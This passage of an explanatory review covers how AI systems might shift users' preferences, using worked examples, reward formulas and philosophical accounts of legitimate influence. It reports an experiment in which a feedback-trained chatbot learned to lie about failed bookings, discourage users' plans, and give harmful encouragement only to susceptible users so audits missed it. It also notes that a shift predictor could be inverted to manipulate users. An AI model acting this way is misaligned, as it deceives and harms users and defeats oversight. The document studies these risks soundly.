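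Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as a learning agent on a small grid, with the mother's answer treated as correct. In one test, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them, so it remained formally undecided between the two goals, and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 by the correct goal. Going to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. An assistant would be doing the same thing if it never asked Alice about her diet because her likely answer would make its job harder.

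Their remedy is to base the AI's goal on what would have happened under some fixed policy. An AI told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. For Alice, this would mean scoring the assistant by how well it satisfies the preferences she would have developed without it.

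This approach has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If Alice notices in June that the rule was badly written, the assistant can treat her correction only as evidence about something already fixed. The assistant also has to estimate what Alice would have wanted without its influence. If it helped her discover that she loves cooking, that discovery is part of the goal only if she would have made it anyway.

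The protection also covers less than the word "uninfluenceable" suggests. It stops the AI from changing its own target but, as with any fixed θ, the AI may still change Alice's tastes if her new behaviour scores better by that target.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can look for these effects in simulated users, whose "true" preferences are known, without changing any real person's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three others, presents a method for predicting how a recommender would shift its users' preferences before deployment. The method infers simulated users' hidden preferences from their choices, using the noisily rational choice rule, and learns from past interactions how those preferences change. It then compares the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as those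 the users started with. Training the recommender with a penalty for the difference kept preferences significantly closer to the safe ones, both for one-step recommenders and for those that planned ahead. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the simulation's true values did.

So a developer could, in principle, measure a recommender's influence on users' preferences before release. But developers have no record of real users' true preferences to check the estimates against, and the results depend on the rule assumed for how preferences lead to choices. Someone also has to decide which preference shifts are safe. Penalizing every departure from Alice's starting preferences would make a recommender less likely to introduce her to music she would come to love.

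In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, another language model gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on that feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation they tried.

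Two of these are close to changing what someone wants. In the first, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down. The chatbot learned to lie and say the booking had gone through, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot can more easily satisfy a user who no longer wants the ticket it can't get.

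In the second, simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. They enjoyed the result and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. As in Bob's case, a change in the person led to a later gain. Williams and colleagues call this part of the set-up unrealistic.

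The other two are weaker evidence of changed preferences, because the chatbot was exploiting wishes and opinions that users already had. In conversations resembling therapy, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' views.

The therapy conversations produced the most worrying result. Williams and colleagues made only some users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13), and otherwise would probably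 see no more than three.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers gave the trained models a private space to reason, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. This fits a definition of influence incentive that doesn't depend on intent.

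These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a manipulative strategy when manipulation is rewarded. They can't show how often it would be rewarded with real people, because the researchers designed the feedback that rewarded it. The persuasion experiments involved real people, but the AI was following instructions and had not learned to shift views to get better ratings. Together, the two kinds of study make it plausible that an AI could learn to change real users because doing so is rewarded, but neither demonstrates it.

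### Does modelling preference change make manipulation easier?

An AI can plan to change Alice's tastes only if it has some information about how they change. Modeling those changes may therefore seem reckless, and it may seem safer to treat her θ as fixed even though it changes.

Carroll and colleagues reply that a system can change people's preferences even if its model leaves preference change out. A feed trained on weeks of Alice's clicks learns which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks. If some of them work by changing her tastes, training will favour those too, whether or not any variable in the system represents her tastes. The chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned from only random variation in its answers and a record of which ones users liked. Carroll and colleagues add that anyone who wants to influence people can already do so by rewarding a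 system for the purchases or habits they want. Avoiding influence as a side effect is harder, and developers need a model of preference change to do it.

I find this convincing for systems that learn from long interactions with the people they serve, but less so for a chatbot trained only on raters' comparisons of single answers. That training has no later steps in which the chatbot could benefit from having changed a rater's preferences. Leaving preference change out therefore does keep the chatbot from learning multi-step plans, although flattery can still succeed within a single answer.

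The objection is also stronger against a working predictor than against a set of definitions. A model that estimates how much each recommendation would change Alice's preferences, so that the change can be penalised, could also be used to pick the recommendations that change them most, simply by reversing the sign of the penalty. A developer could reduce this risk by restricting access to the predictor and using it only to audit finished systems, but would then find problems only after training.

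## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Even a perfect prediction of how Alice's tastes would change would not settle which of those tastes her assistant should serve. The question matters only when the tastes call for different behaviour. Versions of Alice with θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.7 score the two meals differently, but both prefer the salad. A version with θ = 0.4 prefers the burger, scoring it 6.2 and the salad 5.4. If Alice could become that person, no menu is best for all three versions, and "the best policy for Alice" is undefined until someone specifies which version it should serve.

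Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. In their terms, a policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. Write $\Pi^*_\theta$ for the set of all such policies. A dynamic-reward model is normatively ambiguous if no policy belongs to this set for every θ the person could reach, so that the sets have no member in common:

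$$\bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \Pi^*_\theta = \varnothing$$

The ambiguity can depend on which options are available. A dish that scored 9 for both health and pleasure would suit every version of Alice. Bob has no such option, because the original Bob and the believer want opposite things from the AI.

A designer therefore has to choose a rule for scoring everything that happens. Most of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare add up the scores of each step and differ only in whose reward function sets those scores. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which gives an AI a reason to convert Bob.

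### Letting the final self judge

Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person has once the last step is over:

$$U_{\text{final}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The intuition is that people refine what they want through experience, so their judgement in hindsight is the best available. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by swaying that judgement, either by flattering the rater or by hiding the answer's flaws.

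In Bob's case, final reward leads to the wrong result in fewer steps than real-time reward does. It favours converting him even over a single step, while real-time reward favours this only from three steps on. If the AI shows him a video, he ends the step as a believer and gives that step a reward of 100, compared with 10 if the AI leaves him alone.

Hindsight can mislead even without manipulation. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she values having them above having any other. An assistant that served only her final judgement would have no reason to advise her to wait.

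Pettigrew also discusses the problem for nudges, which change how a choice is presented to steer people without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. He credits L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein with the objection that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values.

### Letting the initial self judge

Initial reward goes to the other end and uses the preferences the person starts with:

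$$U_{\text{initial}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If later preferences never affect the score, the AI seems to have no reason to change them. Developers come close to this when they learn a reward model once and then train a system against it over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when the reward model is learned. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

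The intuition is also mistaken, because the best way of giving a person what he wants now may turn him into someone who no longer wants it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the original, which Pettigrew quotes, Parfit recalls that as a young man he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. In Carroll and colleagues' version, Derek now wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike living as a poet once he was doing it.

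They set his dislike at −10 per step. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that encouragement makes Derek a poet from the next step on, and that when it stops he gives up poetry and regains his ambition. The ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step spent as a poet, the reluctant poet gives it −10, and both give 0 to any other step. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Whose preferences score the steps | Encourage him at every step | Encourage him for four steps, then stop | Leave him alone |
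|---|---|---|---|
| Derek's at the start | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Derek's at each moment | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Derek's at the end | −40 | 40 | 0 |

An AI that serves the initial Derek makes him a poet and keeps him in that life, which he dislikes, for four of the five steps. Over 50 steps, it would keep him there for 49 and count a total of 490. The total would be the same if Derek the poet scored each step −1,000, because the objective never uses his scores. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad when judged by what the person feels at the time.

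Final reward produces an odder plan, which they also find in their version. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry until just before the end and then stops, so that he has recovered his ambition when he judges those years.

One can defend the AI that makes Derek a poet, since he wanted that life even without happiness, and people do choose callings that make them miserable. But wanting to be an unhappy poet is different from wanting to become a man who wishes he weren't one, and the model has no direct way to represent Derek's opinion about becoming that man. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score what the AI does and what happens in the world, but not the change from one set of preferences to another.

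This kind of reversal can happen without an AI. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will regret not writing it.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. His day then improves from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but it is worth −5 by his new ones because he worries and still misses his target.

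### Lock-in

Optimizing initial reward can also keep a person's preferences from changing. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences. The best policy then shows him conspiracy videos at every step. If he happens to regain his original outlook, the AI still scores each step by his preferences as a believer, so it shows him another video and converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about AI keeping the values of whole societies from changing and applying it to one person using one system.

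Retraining the reward model from time to time may only collect more evidence of the preferences that the system has maintained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob has a 5% chance of doubting on any given day and that the next video ends his doubts. If developers ask for his preferences on the first of each month, they have a 5% chance each time of reaching him on a day of doubt, so it takes them 20 months on average. Training on everything he said during the month doesn't help much either, because about 95% of it comes from days when he believes. Retraining works better if the system sometimes stops showing him videos for long enough that developers can find out what he wants without them.

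A system can lock someone into a preference by less sinister means. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot put onions in pots and carry finished soups on plates. The person's reward is the game score plus θ for each onion delivered and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes her like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

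Suppose she starts with θ = 0 and wanders to the far side of the kitchen. She could carry an onion back with almost no extra effort and raise the score. But that would move θ to 0.5 and give her a taste for onion work, which has no value under her initial preferences. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has a reason to block her way to the onions. A robot that uses real-time or final reward has a reason to block the plates instead, because someone who loves onions gets 3 points from the three onions in each soup, while someone who loves plates gets 1 point from its single plate.

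### Judging by the life she would have had

People change without AI too, and a rule can allow for that. Natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then under the inaction policy:

$$U_{\text{natural}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This resembles the penalty on preference shifts in Carroll's earlier work on recommender systems. Suppose that, left alone, Alice would be equally likely to have θ = 0.8 or θ = 0.4 next year. A salad next year is then worth (7.8 + 5.4)/2 = 6.6 and a burger (3.4 + 6.2)/2 = 4.8. These values stay the same whatever the assistant does to her tastes in the meantime, so it gains nothing by leading her to love burgers. If she were certain to drift to 0.4 anyway, a burger would be worth 6.2 and a salad 5.4, so the assistant would not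 hold her to her old diet.

Derek's case is also a counterexample to this rule. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the natural course of his preferences matches his initial ones, and under this rule the AI makes him a poet.

The news feed is another counterexample. Inaction there means showing ordinary news, which keeps readers trusting, and in the earlier example a trusting reader scores clickbait 8 and news 5. Under the rule, clickbait is therefore the best choice at every step, with a total of 80 over ten steps. A real reader would score the first piece of clickbait 8 and the other nine 0, for a total of 8, whereas ten pieces of news would have totalled 50.

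The rule also shares a drawback with Armstrong and colleagues' similar remedy. Neither gives a tutor credit for improving a student's preferences.

### Forbidding influence, or the future

If the danger is influence, a designer could forbid it outright and then safely follow the person's present preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose this as constrained real-time reward. Let $\Pi_0$ be the policies that leave the course of the person's preferences as it would be under inaction. Among these, the AI picks one with the highest expected real-time total:

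$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{RT}} \mid \pi\right], \qquad \Pi_0 = \{\pi : P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\}$$

The constraint is so strict that an assistant would break it by raising the chance of Alice coming to like lentils from 10% to 11%. In most of the examples, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies the constraint.

A ban on influencing a person's preferences is sometimes clearly bad for that person. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI could talk Taylor into either career, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. But either career would change Taylor's preferences, so the ban leaves Taylor stuck.

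One-step reward removes the future instead of the influence. At each step, the AI picks the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

An AI that considers only the current step can't plan to benefit from a person's later preferences. Many recommender systems work roughly this way. Carroll and colleagues also put RLHF in this group, though they compare it to final reward as well, because the classification depends on what counts as a step. Clickbait is a familiar failure of this approach. The approach can also lock people into their current preferences, because an AI that meets Bob when he is already a believer gets a reward of 100 for showing him another video and −100 for leaving him alone. And the AI won't nudge Diana, the woman scrolling through bad news, off her couch, because the benefit comes later.

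### Privileging one self

A designer who thinks one version of a person has the right view can use that version throughout:

$$U_{\text{privileged}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This category includes coherent extrapolated volition and methods that try to correct a person's answers for known biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this approach if θ\* is well chosen, but choosing it is hard, as the contrast between Bob and Diana showed.

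A reasonable choice can still go wrong when the AI acts on it. Someone who admires Derek's ambition might give it priority, and the result would again be the reluctant poet.

### Giving every self a veto

The last of the eight objectives avoids choosing between selves. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable self does at least as well under it as under inaction:

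$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement: the AI must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy could replace to make some self better off without making another worse off. They propose the combined rule under the name ParetoUD. It allows the AI to influence a person as long as none of the person's possible selves would object.

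Taylor's case shows how the rule works. The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, so the case is normatively ambiguous, but both prefer either career to being stuck. The AI may therefore encourage one of the careers. The rule doesn't determine which one, so it leaves an important decision about Taylor's life to a tie-break.

Usually the rule permits much less, because an objection from one possible self is enough to stop the AI. The original Bob vetoes the videos, the reluctant poet vetoes poetry, and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. Suppose Alice would eat salads without the assistant, and her θ could end up anywhere from 0, where only pleasure counts, to 1, where only health does. The assistant may replace the salad only with a dish that is at least as healthy and at least as pleasant.

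Selves who never come to exist also have vetoes. Suppose Alice has θ = 0.8, eats burgers when left to herself, and asks the assistant for salads. If the assistant could soothe her to θ = 0.2, that version of her counts as reachable, and it prefers burgers. The assistant would then have to refuse her request because of a self it doesn't intend to create. An AI with more power to change people would have to respect more vetoes, so it could do less for them.

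However, the rule is not always too cautious. Carroll and colleagues find that it lets the AI frighten Charlie into drinking more, a result they mark as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. The rule compares policies separately for each version and holds that version's calm or anxiety fixed, so the change from calm to anxious doesn't count against the plan. Requiring every version of a person to agree can therefore still permit influence that many people would reject.

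### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's alternative is a compromise between selves. Pettigrew has described struggling for years over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued, and deciding that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In Pettigrew's formula, a person choosing an action a should maximise

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a),$$

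where s is a complete way things could go, including how her values develop, P is her present estimate of how likely it is, and $U_{s,i}(a)$ is how much her self at time i would value the outcome. The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each s. Only values need weights. Her present beliefs should already reflect what her past selves knew, but her present values don't include her old ones in the same way.

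Suppose Alice used to have θ = 0.8, now has 0.4, and will have 0.2 next year whatever she eats. She rated the salad 7.8 and the burger 3.4 in the past, rates them 5.4 and 6.2 now, and will rate them 4.2 and 7.6 next year.

| Weights on past, present and future | Salad | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.80 | 5.73 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.36 | 5.08 |

None of these weightings is unreasonable, but they lead to different choices about dinner. The obvious objection is that the answer depends on which weights are chosen. Pettigrew mostly accepts this. He finds few rational constraints on the weights, and says the ones he finds are closer to moral requirements. He instead offers considerations for setting the weights, such as giving more weight to selves who share one's memories and values, or whose sacrifices one now benefits from.

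In one of his cases, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, then suddenly wanted to study physics. The schoolwork she did to support her music got her the university place. He argues that she may give some weight to what she wanted as a musician. By the same reasoning, if Alice is healthy today because she once gave up burgers for years, her former self's preferences deserve some weight when she chooses dinner.

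Some philosophers think that past desires should count for nothing. The case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort, seems to count against this view. Dying and terrified, he wants a priest. If only his latest values count, he should call one, which strikes many people as wrong. Pettigrew thinks the case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bill may still hold his old values while fear interferes with his acting on them. Similarly, Alice may be requesting fast food because she is tempted, while her θ is still 0.8. If so, her assistant can choose the salad without giving her past preferences any weight.

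Weighting different selves also requires their scores to be on a common scale. If the Alice with θ = 0.2 used numbers twice as large, equal weights would give the salad 7.2 and the burger about 8.3, reversing the result in the first row of the table. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether anyone can compare the scores of different selves. One of ParetoUD's main advantages is that it needs no such comparison.

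An AI adds a difficulty that a person choosing for herself has less reason to worry about, because it can create selves in order to collect their votes. Over three steps, the original Bob gives constant conspiracy videos −300, the believer gives them 300, and an undisturbed Bob gives being left alone 30. If the original Bob has weight w and the believer has the rest, converting him is worth

$$-300w + 300(1 - w) = 300 - 600w,$$

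which is more than 30 whenever w is below 0.45. A designer could give less weight to selves that the AI has produced by dubious means, and the formula allows this because the weights can differ with how things go. The designer would then need to know which means are dubious.

### What the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The table shows what the AI does under seven of these objectives in the paper's five main examples, when each person begins in the original state. It omits privileged reward because the results depend on which self the designer picks. When several policies tie, the table lists the one that seems worst, as the paper does.

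| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops | News | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Makes him anxious |
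| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone | Makes him anxious |
| One-step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait while she trusts the feed | Leaves her alone | Makes him anxious |
| Influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Veto for every self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone | Makes him anxious |

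The examples are good evidence against claims of general safety. Derek's case alone is enough to count against the claim that initial reward never gives an AI a reason to change people. The argument is stronger because the AI in these examples already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change the person's reward function, so better information about the person would not solve the problem.

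The charge of excessive caution has less support. Carroll and colleagues mark each choice as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to assess, and they mark none of the AI's choices under the ban on influence as unacceptable in the five cases. The AI does nothing in all five, which is a fault only when it could have done something better. Taylor's case shows this fault in the ban but not in ParetoUD, which lets the AI help Taylor. The best example against ParetoUD is Diana's case, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether the AI should nudge her.

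These eight objectives are not the only options, and there is room to improve on them. For instance, a designer could give a veto only to the selves a person would have without the AI or under the plan in question. If Alice's θ would stay at 0.8 in both cases, the assistant could then bring her the salads she asked for, and the reluctant poet could still veto his career. This would not solve every case, since Diana would stay on the couch and Charlie would still be frightened, but it would do better than ParetoUD on Alice's request and no worse on the other cases here.

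The examples also can't show how often these failures would happen, because they are small and use invented numbers instead of real people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues present them as proofs that failures exist and call for work with human data. The researchers are more hopeful than their conclusion may sound, because people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count. An AI might do the same without maximising any objective that is right in every case.

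For a narrow product, a designer can often pick the rule that suits it. One-step reward is probably fine for a recipe search, and a ban on influence might be reasonable for a news feed. Choosing a rule for a general assistant is harder, because it might deal with both someone like Bob and someone like Diana, and none of these formulas distinguishes between them.

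## When influence on someone's preferences is legitimate

Bob and Diana have the same numbers, so converting Bob must be worse than nudging Diana for some reason the numbers don't capture, perhaps the way the change comes about. The researcher Nora Ammann develops this idea in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, and in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper.

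Her argument has three premises. People's values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. She concludes that alignment must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. A ban on influence deals only with the first problem and would leave Taylor stuck between two careers.

### Judging the process instead of the result

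Ammann borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures. A person whose values change also acquires a new standard for judging the change, so she looks at how the change happened.

In her main example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender keeps showing and becomes obsessed within weeks.

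The result is the same in all three cases, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa. Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her ability to leave. Finley's case falls in between, because nobody used coercion, but the exposure was passive and the platform had commercial reasons for it. One commenter replies that ordinary social groups also change their members' values, since sharing a group's values is easier than pretending to. Elsa's case would then differ only in degree from moving to a new group of friends, and Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

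An AI can prevent legitimate change without persuading anyone. Here Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". People who express a value as a metric tend to notice what the metric covers and overlook the rest. For example, students who measure their learning by their grade average may lose sight of curiosity. An AI that optimises such a metric makes this worse. A company that uses one to screen job applications by its present criteria never meets the unusual candidate who would have shown the company that it wanted something else. Similarly, an assistant that scores Alice's meals only on health and pleasure may never suggest the cooking club she would have come to love.

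Ammann argues that this is a real harm. A society that kept people from taking up new pursuits would restrict their freedom even if it never changed anyone's mind. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should protect their ability to revise their views.

### Four harder cases

Ammann calls her criterion a starting point. The table applies both parts of it to cases that are less clear than the cult.

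| Case | Did the person choose the process? | Can the person stop or redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A child and a teacher | Usually not | Hardly |
| An adult and a therapist | Usually | Yes, though illness can interfere |
| Bob and a feed that radicalises him | One video at a time | Yes, but he wants to less and less |
| Alice and her rule against fast food | Yes, explicitly | Not if the rule works |

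Compulsory schooling does badly on both parts, yet few people object to a teacher who makes a reluctant class read novels until some of the children enjoy them. Ammann says she still wants to test her account on parenting and education. One possible repair is to ask whether the process makes the child better able to choose later. A teacher who shows pupils how to check a claim would pass, and one who punishes questions would fail. But then someone other than the child has to judge the teacher's methods.

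The therapist's influence seems legitimate, since an adult can usually choose a therapist and stop going. Medication is harder to judge. A commenter points out that antidepressants can change someone's values without any reasoning on her part, and that it would be odd to call this illegitimate. Perhaps it is enough that she takes them voluntarily. But the commenter then imagines that the drug unexpectedly causes schizophrenia, which the patient didn't choose. Choosing to start therefore counts for much less if the person has no idea what the process may do to her, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night may have very little idea of how it could change her.

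Bob chooses every video and can close the app whenever he likes. But once he believes the conspiracy, he takes each warning as further proof of it, so he no longer sees any reason to stop. Being able to change course must therefore mean more than being able to quit. A better sign may be whether the person still responds to evidence. The person need not still feel drawn to their old view, because a committed vegetarian may have lost all desire for meat without anyone having wronged her. By this criterion, a feed that leads people to extremism is also just as legitimate as one that leads them to jazz, if both use the same methods. Ammann intends this because she separates whether a change is legitimate from whether its result is good, but a designer would probably need to consider both.

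The two parts of the criterion conflict when someone binds her future self. Alice freely chose her rule, but it works by stopping her from changing course when she is tempted. A commenter describes a more extreme case, in which someone gets a million dollars for taking a pill that makes her 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so she might take one and sign a contract against taking more. Her later self would object to the contract, and the commenter doesn't know whether the contract would be legitimate. Another commenter says that some changes, like crossing a hanging bridge, are dangerous to stop halfway.

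Ammann agrees that a person can be better off committed for a while. But she is wary of relying on what a better-informed future self would approve, because there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would accept. She would keep the criterion even though it rules out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

One compromise is a rule that Alice can cancel only by asking twice, a week apart. If cravings come independently on one day in five, only a fifth of the requests she makes during a craving will be followed by another craving when the second request is due. If she has really changed her mind, she waits only a week.

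### Letting people decide how they may change

One commenter rejects Ammann's first premise, arguing that the things people value for their own sake should never change and that whatever does change is only a means to them. The commenter concedes that real people are not coherent enough to have such permanent values. But the commenter's list of these values includes standards for how a person's other preferences should change, and those standards could be used to test whether influence is legitimate.

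In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose building on standards of this kind. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one comes to have a preference. Someone might want to enjoy exercise but refuse to acquire that preference through subliminal messages. They cite Ben Colburn's argument that such methods violate autonomy because people unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference.

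Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to recommender systems. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that changed his taste would be helping him. They therefore object to the method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which penalises a system for moving users away from "safe" preferences. They say that in practice the method treats a shift as natural if random recommendations would also have produced it, which does not establish whether the user would welcome the shift.

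They propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something that would change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. The recommender could also tell the user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say that this isn't her taste. Alice's assistant would have had to ask whether she wanted to worry less about her health before it started soothing her.

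The main attraction of this test is that Alice applies it herself. But the assistant can't ask about an effect it hasn't predicted, and such predictions are hard to check. Her answers may also conflict. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone still has to weigh the two. A designer can't avoid this by asking what she would want after calm reflection, because trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and some people think their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

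The more serious difficulty is that a system could change the meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. But they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what Alice wants for lunch, but it might take something like a chronic illness to change her wish to be healthy.

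Stability makes manipulation slower, but an AI that plans far enough ahead could still gain from it. If it took 30 burger dinners to change Alice's tastes for good, instead of the ten in the earlier example, the assistant would have to plan 141 dinners ahead to gain, instead of 47.

One way to address this problem is to count autonomy among the things Alice wants. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) accepts this approach when preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, but points out that autonomy is also one of the conditions under which people form preferences. If the assistant has already taught Alice to enjoy having decisions made for her, her low score for autonomy is not evidence that she has lost little.

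Her answers from before she used the assistant avoid this problem, because the assistant can't have influenced them. But they become outdated, and holding her to them for years would be another form of lock-in.

### Setting limits on the course of change

Kanwal and Tran treat preference change as something for designers to steer within limits. Their model tracks the person's beliefs separately from her preferences:

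$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world, $b_t$ is what the person believes about it and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The preference state $\theta_t$ now has layers for short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The last term, $m_t$, is how the system presents information and options, and designers and institutions control it. News about the burger recipe would change Alice's $b_t$, but her $\theta_t$ could stay the same.

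The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions. Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, borrowing the term from Franklin and colleagues, although here designers have to specify them.

The first is inner coherence. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers disagree in a situation $s_t$, their total disagreement must stay within a tolerance:

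$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Alice's layers disagree when she craves a burger but thinks of herself as someone who eats well. The assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her resist the craving or by soothing her until she no longer thinks of herself that way, and the formula would score both equally well. The formula would also penalize someone who is working to acquire a new value and expects months of inner conflict.

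The second condition, reflective endorsement, requires that $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ also stay below a limit. This quantity measures how strongly the person, judging by her preferences at the end, would rather things had gone differently. Like final reward, this test permits Bob's conversion and the plan that lets Derek's ambition return just before the end. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a period of time instead, which would probably rule out Derek's case but not Bob's.

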